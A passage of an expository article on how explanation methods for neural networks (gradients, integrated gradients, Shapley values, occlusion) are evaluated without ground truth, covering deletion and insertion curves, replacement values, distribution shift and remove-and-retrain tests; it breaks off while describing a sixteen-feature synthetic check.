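# Testing explanation methods when the right explanation is unknown

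## Why explanations of neural networks have no answer key

An explanation method is a procedure for identifying what a trained neural network's output depended on, such as certain pixels of a photograph, words of a sentence, or internal parts of the network. These methods exist because nobody writes the rules that a network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right on example data, and the finished network contains no written reason for a diagnosis or a refused loan. Anyone who wants a reason has to extract it afterwards, and there are dozens of ways to do so.

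Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications relevant to scoring such methods and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, people would not need an explanation method if they already knew what mattered to the model. All of these metrics therefore have to work without a ground truth, meaning a correct explanation known independently of the method under test.

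Anyone with a network's file can read every weight and rerun every step, so *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats a network as a complete causal graph from input to output. But people cannot follow the full arithmetic. An explanation is a much shorter substitute that leaves things out, and nobody has a list of the right things to keep.

### What the methods compute

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) mattered to one output. For images and text, people usually see the scores as a heatmap. Most methods need a point of comparison, since a pixel mattered only relative to what would have happened without it. A network that requires a full image cannot process one with missing pixels, so they must be filled with a replacement value, which many papers call the baseline. For images, it is often black.

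Write $f$ for the network's output, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the replacement values. Five methods come up again and again:

- Gradient: $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount.
- Gradient times input: $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$.
- Integrated gradients: $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the average gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$.
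- Occlusion: the drop in output when $x'_i$ replaces $x_i$ and everything else stays the same.
- Shapley values: switch the features from $x'$ to $x$ one at a time, note how much each switch changes the output, and average over all possible orders.

Attribution methods can rank features in opposite ways, even on a formula that anyone can check by hand. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in investment $x_1$ and 1,000 dollars in $x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which ranks $x_2$ first, but multiplying each gradient by its input gives 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, which ranks $x_1$ first. Neither ranking is a mistake. An investor could use the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar,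 and the product to see how much of the predicted capital comes from each investment.

The plain gradient can also be zero for an input that produced the whole output. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ produced all of the output. To address this, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposes integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a path, here from 0 to 2, and so include the part where the output rises.

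Other explanations describe the inside of the network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. They find circuits mostly by ablation, which means overwriting the value of an input feature or an internal component and running the model again. The new value may be zero, the component's average over ordinary text, or its value on another input. Mueller illustrates the last option with subject-verb agreement. After "The manager", a language model should rate "is" as more likely than "are". The researcher runs the model on "The managers", copies one component's activation into the run on "The manager", and measures how much this raises the likelihood of "are" relative to "is". A large increase suggests that the component is involved in subject-verb agreement.

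Ablation can cause distribution shift, meaning that the inputs or activations in the test differ from those in training. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a photograph with a thousand pixels blacked out may resemble nothing in the training set, and the output may drop for that reason alone. The same can happen inside the network. Mueller repeats an example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Replacing each activation with its average moves the pair to the centre of the circle, a point that no real input produces.

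### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model itself computes, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. (The vocabulary is not settled. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation*, found papers that use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity; "fidelity" often means faithfulness.)

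*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for distinguishing an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. For example, a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because nothing in it gives the judge a reason to doubt it.

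Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's work does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the odd punctuation highlights would lead them to reject wrong answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

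Many studies nevertheless score explanations against human annotations. For images, the annotation is a box around the object or an outline of it (a segmentation mask), and a heatmap scores well if its highlighted area falls inside. For text, the annotation is a set of words that annotators picked out as justifying a label. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes such highlights in a hate-speech dataset as potential "ground-truth explanations", though under the heading of plausibility. These annotations are ground truth about where an object is or why a person would call a post hateful, but not about what the model used.

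Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that did well on a standard collection of photographs in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, and on those pictures the heatmap highlighted the corner with the tag. Removing the tag made the horse prediction much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. The heatmap had correctly shown what the classifier relied on. Scoring it against an outline of the horse would have marked it wrong, and would have passed any method that highlights the horse regardless of what the classifier uses.

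Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the test items. A human annotator would expect the question to matter, but a faithful attribution may give it very little weight for many of those items.

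In medicine, experts make the annotations, so it is more tempting to treat them as an answer key. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour, with and without an extra objective that pushes its heatmaps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. Radiologists had outlined the tumours. With the extra objective, the hottest pixel fell inside the outline in 36.02% of scans instead of 27.24%, and the share of heat inside it rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. For pituitary tumours, the network was right about 94% of the time, yet the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. The heatmaps may still be correct, because earlier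 work had shown that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour. The study shows that overlap with expert outlines can increase without consistent improvement in faithfulness scores, but it used one dataset, one architecture and one random seed, so it is weak evidence about the extra objective in general.

Poor overlap between an explanation and the mask may mean that the model uses the background or that the explanation misrepresents the model, and we can't tell which from the mask. Good overlap can also mislead. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that an unfaithful map can still fall on the target when the model relies on context that occurs with it. The mask is a fair test of the model if we already trust the explanation, but here we are testing whether to trust it.

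Ju and colleagues accept that agreement with human annotations is some evidence for an explanation. Many attribution methods never see the annotations, so a match may come from the model. It may also come from how the pictures are composed. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a method that highlighted the centre of every picture would match many of the annotated masks.

### More than one meaning of "important"

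Even if someone could follow everything a model computes, the question of what mattered might still have several answers. For example, a model could output 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, written $x_1$ OR $x_2$. If both inputs are 1 and the replacement value is 0, replacing either input alone changes nothing, but replacing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion, applied to one input at a time, therefore gives each input a score of zero, although the two together account for the entire output.

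Shapley values give a different result. They average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched from 0 to 1. The first input switched on raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each input gets one half.

OR can be compared with AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Computing gradients requires a smooth function, so the scores below use $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ for OR and $x_1x_2$ for AND, which match the logic whenever the inputs are 0 or 1.

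| Method | Scores for $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | Scores for $x_1$ AND $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Occlusion gives different scores for OR and AND, but the scores add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, even though the output changed by 1 in both cases. Shapley values and integrated gradients add up correctly but give the same scores for OR and AND. These two methods can also disagree with each other. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs 1 and 3 and replacement values of 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values give one half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, acknowledged that preferring one result to the other seems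 "somewhat subjective".

The Shapley value also has more than one definition. One version fills in absent features without regard to the remaining features, while another uses values that are likely given those features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows that, under the second version, a feature can receive credit even if changing it never changes the output. For example, a lending model that uses only income could appear to use the applicant's postcode because the two are correlated. Researchers disagree about whether this is an error or a useful warning about a proxy.

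The OR case matters for circuits too. Philosophers illustrate it with two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. If either rock were taken away, the bottle would still break. Mueller argues that researchers who ablate components one at a time will systematically miss causes of this kind. As of 2024, nobody had shown such strict redundancy in a large language model, and Mueller notes that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each component can still be detected. Researchers had, however, found backup components that take over only after the usual one is ablated.

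In lending, the choice of definition has legal consequences. A lender in the United States that refuses credit must state the actual principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks these reasons by Shapley value. In their invented example, an applicant's short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds any alone. A delinquency adds 3 points by itself, and credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either item on the notice. If the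 entry for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but would fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both were bad, correcting only one would not remove the penalty, so the ranking would attribute it to neither.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what a reader should take the explanation to mean about the model. In practice, the choice of score settles this, usually without comment. Suppose both inputs to $x_1$ OR $x_2$ are true, and an explanation names only $x_1$. If a score is based on keeping the named input and replacing the other, the explanation gets full marks because the output doesn't change. If the score is based on how much the output drops when the named input is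 replaced, the same explanation gets zero. Shanklin and colleagues show that two published scores built on these ideas can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third, which measures how well the attributions predict changes in the output. Each score depends on a definition of importance, and some disagreements over which method is more faithful are about that definition.

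Researchers work around the missing answer key in two ways. One is to compute a score that doesn't require a known answer. They can delete what the explanation marks as important and watch the output, retrain the model without it, or check that the explanation changes when the model does. These scores work on ordinary networks, but they build in a definition of a good explanation, and deletion also causes some distribution shift. The other way is to plant the answer by deliberately building what matters into the data or model, and then grade explanations against it. This provides a real key, but only for a network prepared for the test, which may differ from the networks people want to understand.

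## Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test overwrites the input features that an explanation ranks highest and records how fast the model's output falls. If the output depended on those features, it should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature overwritten, restores the top-ranked ones first, and records how fast the output recovers. Neither test requires human annotations, retraining or access to the network's internals.

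### From a ranking to a score

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the two tests their usual form for images. To score a heatmap by deletion, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Overwrite the highest-ranked pixels, a fixed number at a time, with the replacement value, and record the probability after each step.
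4. When no original pixels remain, plot the probability against the fraction of pixels overwritten and take the area under the curve.

A small area means the probability dropped early, which is a good result for the heatmap. For insertion, the researcher starts from the fully overwritten image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a different replacement for each test. On a plain background, a patch of restored pixels that happens to be oval can look like a balloon, and the classifier may report a balloon with high probability. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

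The RISE paper's own heatmap method, also called RISE, blacks out thousands of random parts of an image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, it had the best deletion area of four methods (0.108, against 0.142 for the worst) and the best insertion area (0.727, against 0.662). But the deletion test also blacks out pixels, so some of RISE's lead may come from that similarity.

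The idea is older than RISE. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, started from a test known as pixel flipping, which switched the pixels of black-and-white images to their opposite value. To extend it to colour photographs, they filled square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, most important region first, and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They averaged the fall in output over all the steps and all the images:

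$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image with $k$ regions perturbed, $L$ is the number of regions, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. The name is short for "area over the perturbation curve". A high value is good, whereas the RISE version uses the area under the curve, so a low value is good there.

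Samek and colleagues also ran the same test on a random explanation of the same size, as a control. A classifier fails on any photograph once enough of it is gone, so a falling curve means little without a random one to compare it with. In one of their comparisons, where the network was trained on one collection of scene photographs and tested on another, gradient heatmaps did worse than random order.

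For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores that correspond to deletion and insertion. Write $m(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class on the full text $x$, and $r$ for the words that the explanation selects:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability falls when the selected words are removed, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, so a lower value is better. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

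On film reviews, random word scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, did better on both, with 0.187 and 0.093. On long medical articles, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.006, compared with −0.001 for random scores. The model for those articles performed poorly, and DeYoung and colleagues found that orderings differ little when that happens. A low score can therefore result from a weak model as well as a weak explanation.

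### The replacement value can decide the winner

For example, the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 7 at the point $x = (1, 4)$. The gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input gives 3 and 4, so it ranks $x_2$ first. A deletion test has only two steps here, so we can work out the curve for each ranking by hand.

| Replacement value | Outputs with $x_1$ first | Area | Outputs with $x_2$ first | Area | Winner |
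|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7, 4, 0 | 3.75 | 7, 3, 0 | 3.25 | Gradient times input |
| (0, 3) | 7, 4, 3 | 4.5 | 7, 6, 3 | 5.5 | Gradient |

Each area is the mean height of the curve. For the outputs 7, 3, 0, the first step averages 5 and the second 1.5, so the area is 3.25. Both rows use the same model, input and pair of explanations. Changing only the replacement value for $x_2$, from 0 to 3, changes which explanation scores better.

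In any linear model, overwriting feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight and $x'_i$ its replacement value. The best order overwrites the features with the largest drops first. With replacement values $(0, 0)$, the drops are 3 and 4, which are the scores from gradient times input. With $(0, 3)$, they are 3 and 1. The gradient gets the best deletion score in the second row only because its scores happen to fall in the same order. Integrated gradients or occlusion would get the best possible score in both rows if they used the same replacement values as the test, and the same is true for any linear model.

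Insertion leads to the same conclusions. Restoring features from most to least important produces the same inputs, in reverse order, as deleting them from least to most important. With $(0, 3)$, restoring $x_1$ first gives outputs of 3, 6 and 7 and an area of 5.5, while restoring $x_2$ first gives outputs of 3, 4 and 7 and an area of 4.5.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) state two general results about which methods score best on deletion. When the replacement value is zero, the best possible deletion scores for a linear model come from gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which all rank features by $w_i x_i$. When the replacement adds random noise to a feature instead of erasing it, they conclude that the plain gradient is optimal, as is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

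The second result has a sign error as printed. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each feature by one half on average, which increases the output when the feature's weight is positive. In the example above, adding noise to $x_1$ first gives average outputs of 7, 8.5 and 9, and adding it to $x_2$ first gives 7, 7.5 and 9. Starting with $x_2$ therefore gives the lower area, but the gradient ranks $x_1$ first. Subtracting the noise would make the result correct, while noise that averages to zero would give every order the same average area. With the sign corrected, it is still true that the best order depends only on the weights under additive noise, but on both the weights and the inputs under zero replacement.

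Real networks are not linear, so Picard and colleagues also ran the test on a ResNet50, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the same network and varied the replacement. Their 11 replacements fall into four families: adding noise, filling with a single value such as zero or the mean, using local material such as shuffled nearby pixels, and keeping only part of the image's frequency content. The deletion ranking of the methods changed markedly with the replacement. Rankings were equally unstable on a vision transformer.

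Researchers had proposed a combined score, insertion area minus deletion area, to make rankings consistent. Picard and colleagues computed it for 12 methods and 10 replacements and found that the score still depended on the replacement. They suggest that the earlier evidence of stability came from testing only replacements that remove fairly little information.

A deletion score is still meaningful, but it depends on the replacement value, much as an attribution does. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report such choices alongside every attribution, and studies should do the same for deletion scores. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is incomplete unless it names the replacement value, even for a function as simple as $3x_1 + x_2$.

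### Why a fall in the output is ambiguous

The output may fall because the network lost evidence, or only because the altered image differed from the training images, a problem called distribution shift. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection to deletion tests and proposed retraining the model on the altered images.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the objection needs a firmer basis. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing part of the input is clearly what caused the fall. A model trained on such altered inputs would be a different model. But it is unclear whether the fall reflects anything that this model learned.

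Their example is a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token. Every input then becomes a lone mask token, so every importance score depends on the model's output for that token. The training data contained no mask tokens, so that output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Suppose two copies of the model both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one outputs 0.5 for the mask token and the other outputs 0.9. The word's importance is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "superb".

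People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned" when its scores partly reflect a random seed, and they apply the same criticism to deletion scores.

The shift can distort comparisons between methods, because there is no reason to expect it to lower every method's curve by the same amount. The test may remove scattered single pixels for one heatmap and a compact block for another, and a network can react very differently to the two. Petsiuk and colleagues built their masks from coarse cells partly because masking pixels independently can change the output sharply, and a deletion test on a speckled heatmap masks pixels in much the same way.

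Hase and colleagues measured how much the manner of removal matters. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on text classification with ten random seeds each, then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the words in five ways:

- putting a mask token in the word's place;
- blocking the model's attention to the word;
- cutting the word out and closing the gap;
- setting the word's internal vector to zero;
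- averaging the output over plausible substitute words.

Each method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy came from how it removed them. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. On one dataset, zeroed vectors reduced it by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. Accuracy with plausible substitutes was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best option.

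Their remedy is to train the models on altered inputs too. They pair each training text with a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

The explanation scores also changed a lot. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the same search procedure found explanations with a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points on ordinary models and 31.6 on the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues infer that high scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs, where a small change can send the output to 0 or 1. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish how much of the original score was spurious. Training on texts full of gaps may also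 have made the models spread their reliance over more words, in which case the lower comprehensiveness would describe them accurately.

The remedy is also available only to people who control the training. Anyone who retrained a finished model in order to explain it would be explaining a different model. Hase and colleagues add that they cannot guarantee that the remedy eliminates the influence of the random seed.

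### Insertion far from the training data

Picard and colleagues found that changing the replacement barely affected the insertion rankings on ResNet50, even though they had derived algebraically that insertion should depend on it as much as deletion does. To find out why, they measured how unfamiliar each intermediate image was by comparing the network's internal activations for that image with those for the nearest training image.

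Insertion begins with a fully overwritten image, which is far from anything in the training set. On average, about 80% of the insertion area came from images that were still far away. Deletion begins with a real photograph, and about 80% of its area came from images near the training data. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion scores mostly show how quickly a heatmap brings the network back to familiar territory. The stable ranking is then a poor recommendation, since methods can keep the same order under every replacement and still owe it to the network's behaviour on strange images. (The stability was not complete either: on the vision transformer, the insertion ranking shifted somewhat.)

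Two earlier papers preferred deletion for this reason. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps dominate both scores, and that in insertion the images at those steps are all close to the replacement image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that the two tests suit different heatmaps. Its attribution method works on a grid. Finer grids, which give sharper maps, improved deletion scores, while coarser grids improved insertion scores. A spread-out map restores more secondary detail early in insertion, which helps the network recognise a nearly empty picture.

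Both papers had a conflict of interest in choosing between deletion and insertion, because each introduced an attribution method that scored worse than RISE on insertion. The argument about distance from the training data holds regardless, but the choice of metric also determines which method ranks best.

The same explanation method can rank first on deletion and last on insertion. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image with its class. For deletion, they overwrote each method's top 20% of pixels inside an object with the image's mean colour. For insertion, they restored those pixels to a blank image. A method that occludes the cells of a grid had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score on both datasets. The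 best insertion score on both went to a method that pools gradients over the whole image and so produces broad maps.

The insertion figures were noisy. On the larger set of runs, the broad maps gained 0.281 and the grid method 0.097, but the broad maps' gain had a standard deviation of 0.196 across runs. Like RISE, the grid method has an advantage on the deletion test because it works by covering parts of the image, which is also how the test scores it. Sakib and colleagues treat insertion as a complementary diagnostic and advise against ranking methods by it alone.

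### The search for a better replacement

An ideal replacement would remove all the information in a region and still leave an image similar to the training data. Picard and colleagues tested replacements on both criteria, measuring information removal by the fall in the network's raw class scores and similarity by the distance from the training data. No replacement did well on both, and those that removed the most information also moved images furthest from the training data.

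A replacement that looks blank to people can also be misleading. When Picard and colleagues showed the network images made up entirely of the replacement, it still confidently predicted particular classes for most of them. A network may, for example, have learned to associate flat grey with a particular class.

Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement for a deleted region should not depend on the image under test, which rules out using a generative model to fill the gap realistically. Their example is the well-known case of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap marks the snow. When the deletion test removes it, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter landscape. The classifier's output stays high, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. A heatmap that wrongly marks the dog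 does no better, since the model fills that gap with snow too, which adds to the evidence for a husky.

One proposal is to choose the replacement for deleted pixels separately for each model. The method starts with an image whose frequency content matches the dataset average, then adjusts it until the activations just before the network's final layer are as close to zero as possible. The final layer's output then depends almost entirely on its fixed offsets, so the image gives the network almost no evidence for any class. The resulting textured pattern looks quite different for each of the nine networks tested. It balanced the study's two measures better than existing replacements did.

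Some of that success follows from how the replacement is constructed. An image that sets the last activations to zero will almost automatically lower the class scores, which is the paper's measure of removal. It also can't be very far from the training data on the paper's other measure, because its distance to the nearest training image is at most the size of the smallest training activations. Both arguments apply only to an image made entirely of the replacement. Nearly all the steps in a deletion test use mixtures, with patches of texture pasted into a photograph, and for those the evidence is only empirical.

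Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment procedure may not find the best image, and that any replacement that doesn't depend on the photograph will keep some of the trade-off. Also, when each network has its own replacement value, deletion areas from different networks can't be compared directly.

### Attributions made to score well

If the area under the curve measures faithfulness, the most direct way to get a faithful attribution is to search for the ranking with the best area. Hase and colleagues tried several such searches on text. The simplest draws random sets of words, scores each with the metric itself, and keeps the best, using at most about 1,000 runs of the model.

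This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The largest gap was 21.5 points, on a dataset of sentence pairs, where LIME's selected words scored 20.0 and the best random draw scored −1.5. A negative value means the model was more confident in its answer with only a few surviving words than with the whole text. The only method that consistently beat random search was a more efficient search that starts from ten random sets and improves each by small changes.

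With images there are far too many sets of pixels to sample like this. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce heatmaps with good areas. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and works in a loop:

1. The second network takes the classifier's internal activations for an image and outputs a score for each pixel.
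2. The procedure picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring pixels, and overwrites the rest.
3. The classifier runs on the result, and training adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the original class.

Each value of $k$ is one point on the insertion curve, so training on random values of $k$ improves the area under the whole curve on average. Choosing the top $k$ is all-or-nothing, so gradients cannot pass through it. Møller and colleagues therefore add random noise to the scores and use a smoothed threshold when computing gradients.

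One experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, and scored each explanation method by insertion area minus deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older network, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Once trained, Ra-NEM took an average of 0.004 seconds to produce a heatmap, while RISE took 12.8 seconds.

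Møller and colleagues checked whether the replacement value affected the result. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur, so the score depended heavily on the replacement. It outperformed RISE and integrated gradients with all three, but it had also been trained on all three. The check therefore shows that the method learned to handle these replacements, but gives little evidence of how it would perform with others.

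Optimising the area directly makes it urgent to decide whether a good area defines faithfulness or is only a proxy for it. Anyone who accepts the definition should welcome Ra-NEM, and Møller and colleagues openly assume that a good area is worth having. If the area is a proxy, optimising it is riskier, because a network trained on the score may improve it by finding pixels that carry the classifier's evidence or pixels that merely disrupt its output when removed. Ra-NEM's heatmaps do change when Møller and colleagues randomise the classifier's weights, so it is not simply outlining objects, but heatmaps that exploited the classifier's weaknesses would change too.

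Even a perfect optimiser cannot always find one ranking that gives the best set of features at every size. Møller and colleagues explain that such a ranking exists only if the best set of $n$ features always lies inside the best set of $n + 1$, which they concede is unrealistic for many models. For example, take $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2x_3$, with all inputs at 1 and replacement values of 0. The best single feature to keep is $x_1$, which gives an output of 2, but the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$, which gives 3. The insertion area is larger when $x_1$ is restored first (2.17, against 1.83 for starting with $x_2$ and $x_3$), so the top two features in the winning ranking give an output of only 2.

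### Controlling how much text remains

Overwriting whole words is a crude way to test a language model, so some researchers use softer versions. One version scales each word's attribution score to between 0 and 1, then uses it as the probability of keeping the word (soft sufficiency) or removing it (soft comprehensiveness). The test sets the internal vectors of removed words to zero and measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word move. Both measures are scaled so that higher is better.

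Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. A method that gives high scores to most words keeps more of the text, and keeping more text usually changes the model's behavior less. On film reviews, with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, and none of the established methods in the comparison exceeded 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher than random, with 0.138 while keeping 62 words.

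Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a common power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. With scores of 0.81 and 0.09, for instance, the test keeps 45% of words on average. Taking square roots ($\alpha = ½$) changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.3, which preserves their order but raises the share to 60%. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

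When the amount of text was controlled, random scores dropped to last place or close to it on soft sufficiency, and no attribution method dominated. On soft comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the best average for both language models tested. For one model, however, its lead came from a single dataset, BoolQ, where scores were several times larger than on the other four datasets and Grad-ELLM's 2.398 was the highest. Its average over the other four was 0.55, behind two simpler methods at 0.57.

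Huang and Chan acknowledge that the correction doesn't remove the distribution shift, since a sentence with half its word vectors set to zero is still unlike anything from training. They also found that attribution methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words remained. They could not tell whether these tasks need too much context for any short selection of words to do well, or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest.

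## Removing features and retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues tried to take distribution shift out of the deletion test by training new networks on the altered images. They called their test ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works like this:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute a heatmap for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, overwrite the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the dataset's average colour.
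3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeat the training until there are five networks to average over.
5. Do the same with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels overwritten.

A sharp fall in accuracy is a good result for the heatmap, because it means the new networks could not make up for the missing pixels.

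Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on the photo datasets Food-101, Birdsnap and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images of all kinds. They also ran a reverse version of the test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and overwrites the rest. Together, the two versions required 540 altered datasets and, with five networks trained on each, 2,700 training runs.

Their case for retraining rests on what happens when the deleted pixels are random. On intact ImageNet photographs, the network was right 76.68% of the time. With a random 90% of the pixels overwritten, its accuracy was 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was therefore still in the images, and the original network could not use it. (Some of the recovery may come from the new networks learning to use evidence that the original ignored, so the whole gap is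 not necessarily an effect of distribution shift.)

### A check with sixteen features

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data where they knew which features carried information. Each example has 16 features, computed as

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

and the label says whether $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four places, so only four features contain the signal $z$. All 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$, in proportions set by $\mathbf{d}$, and each has a little noise $\epsilon$ of its own.

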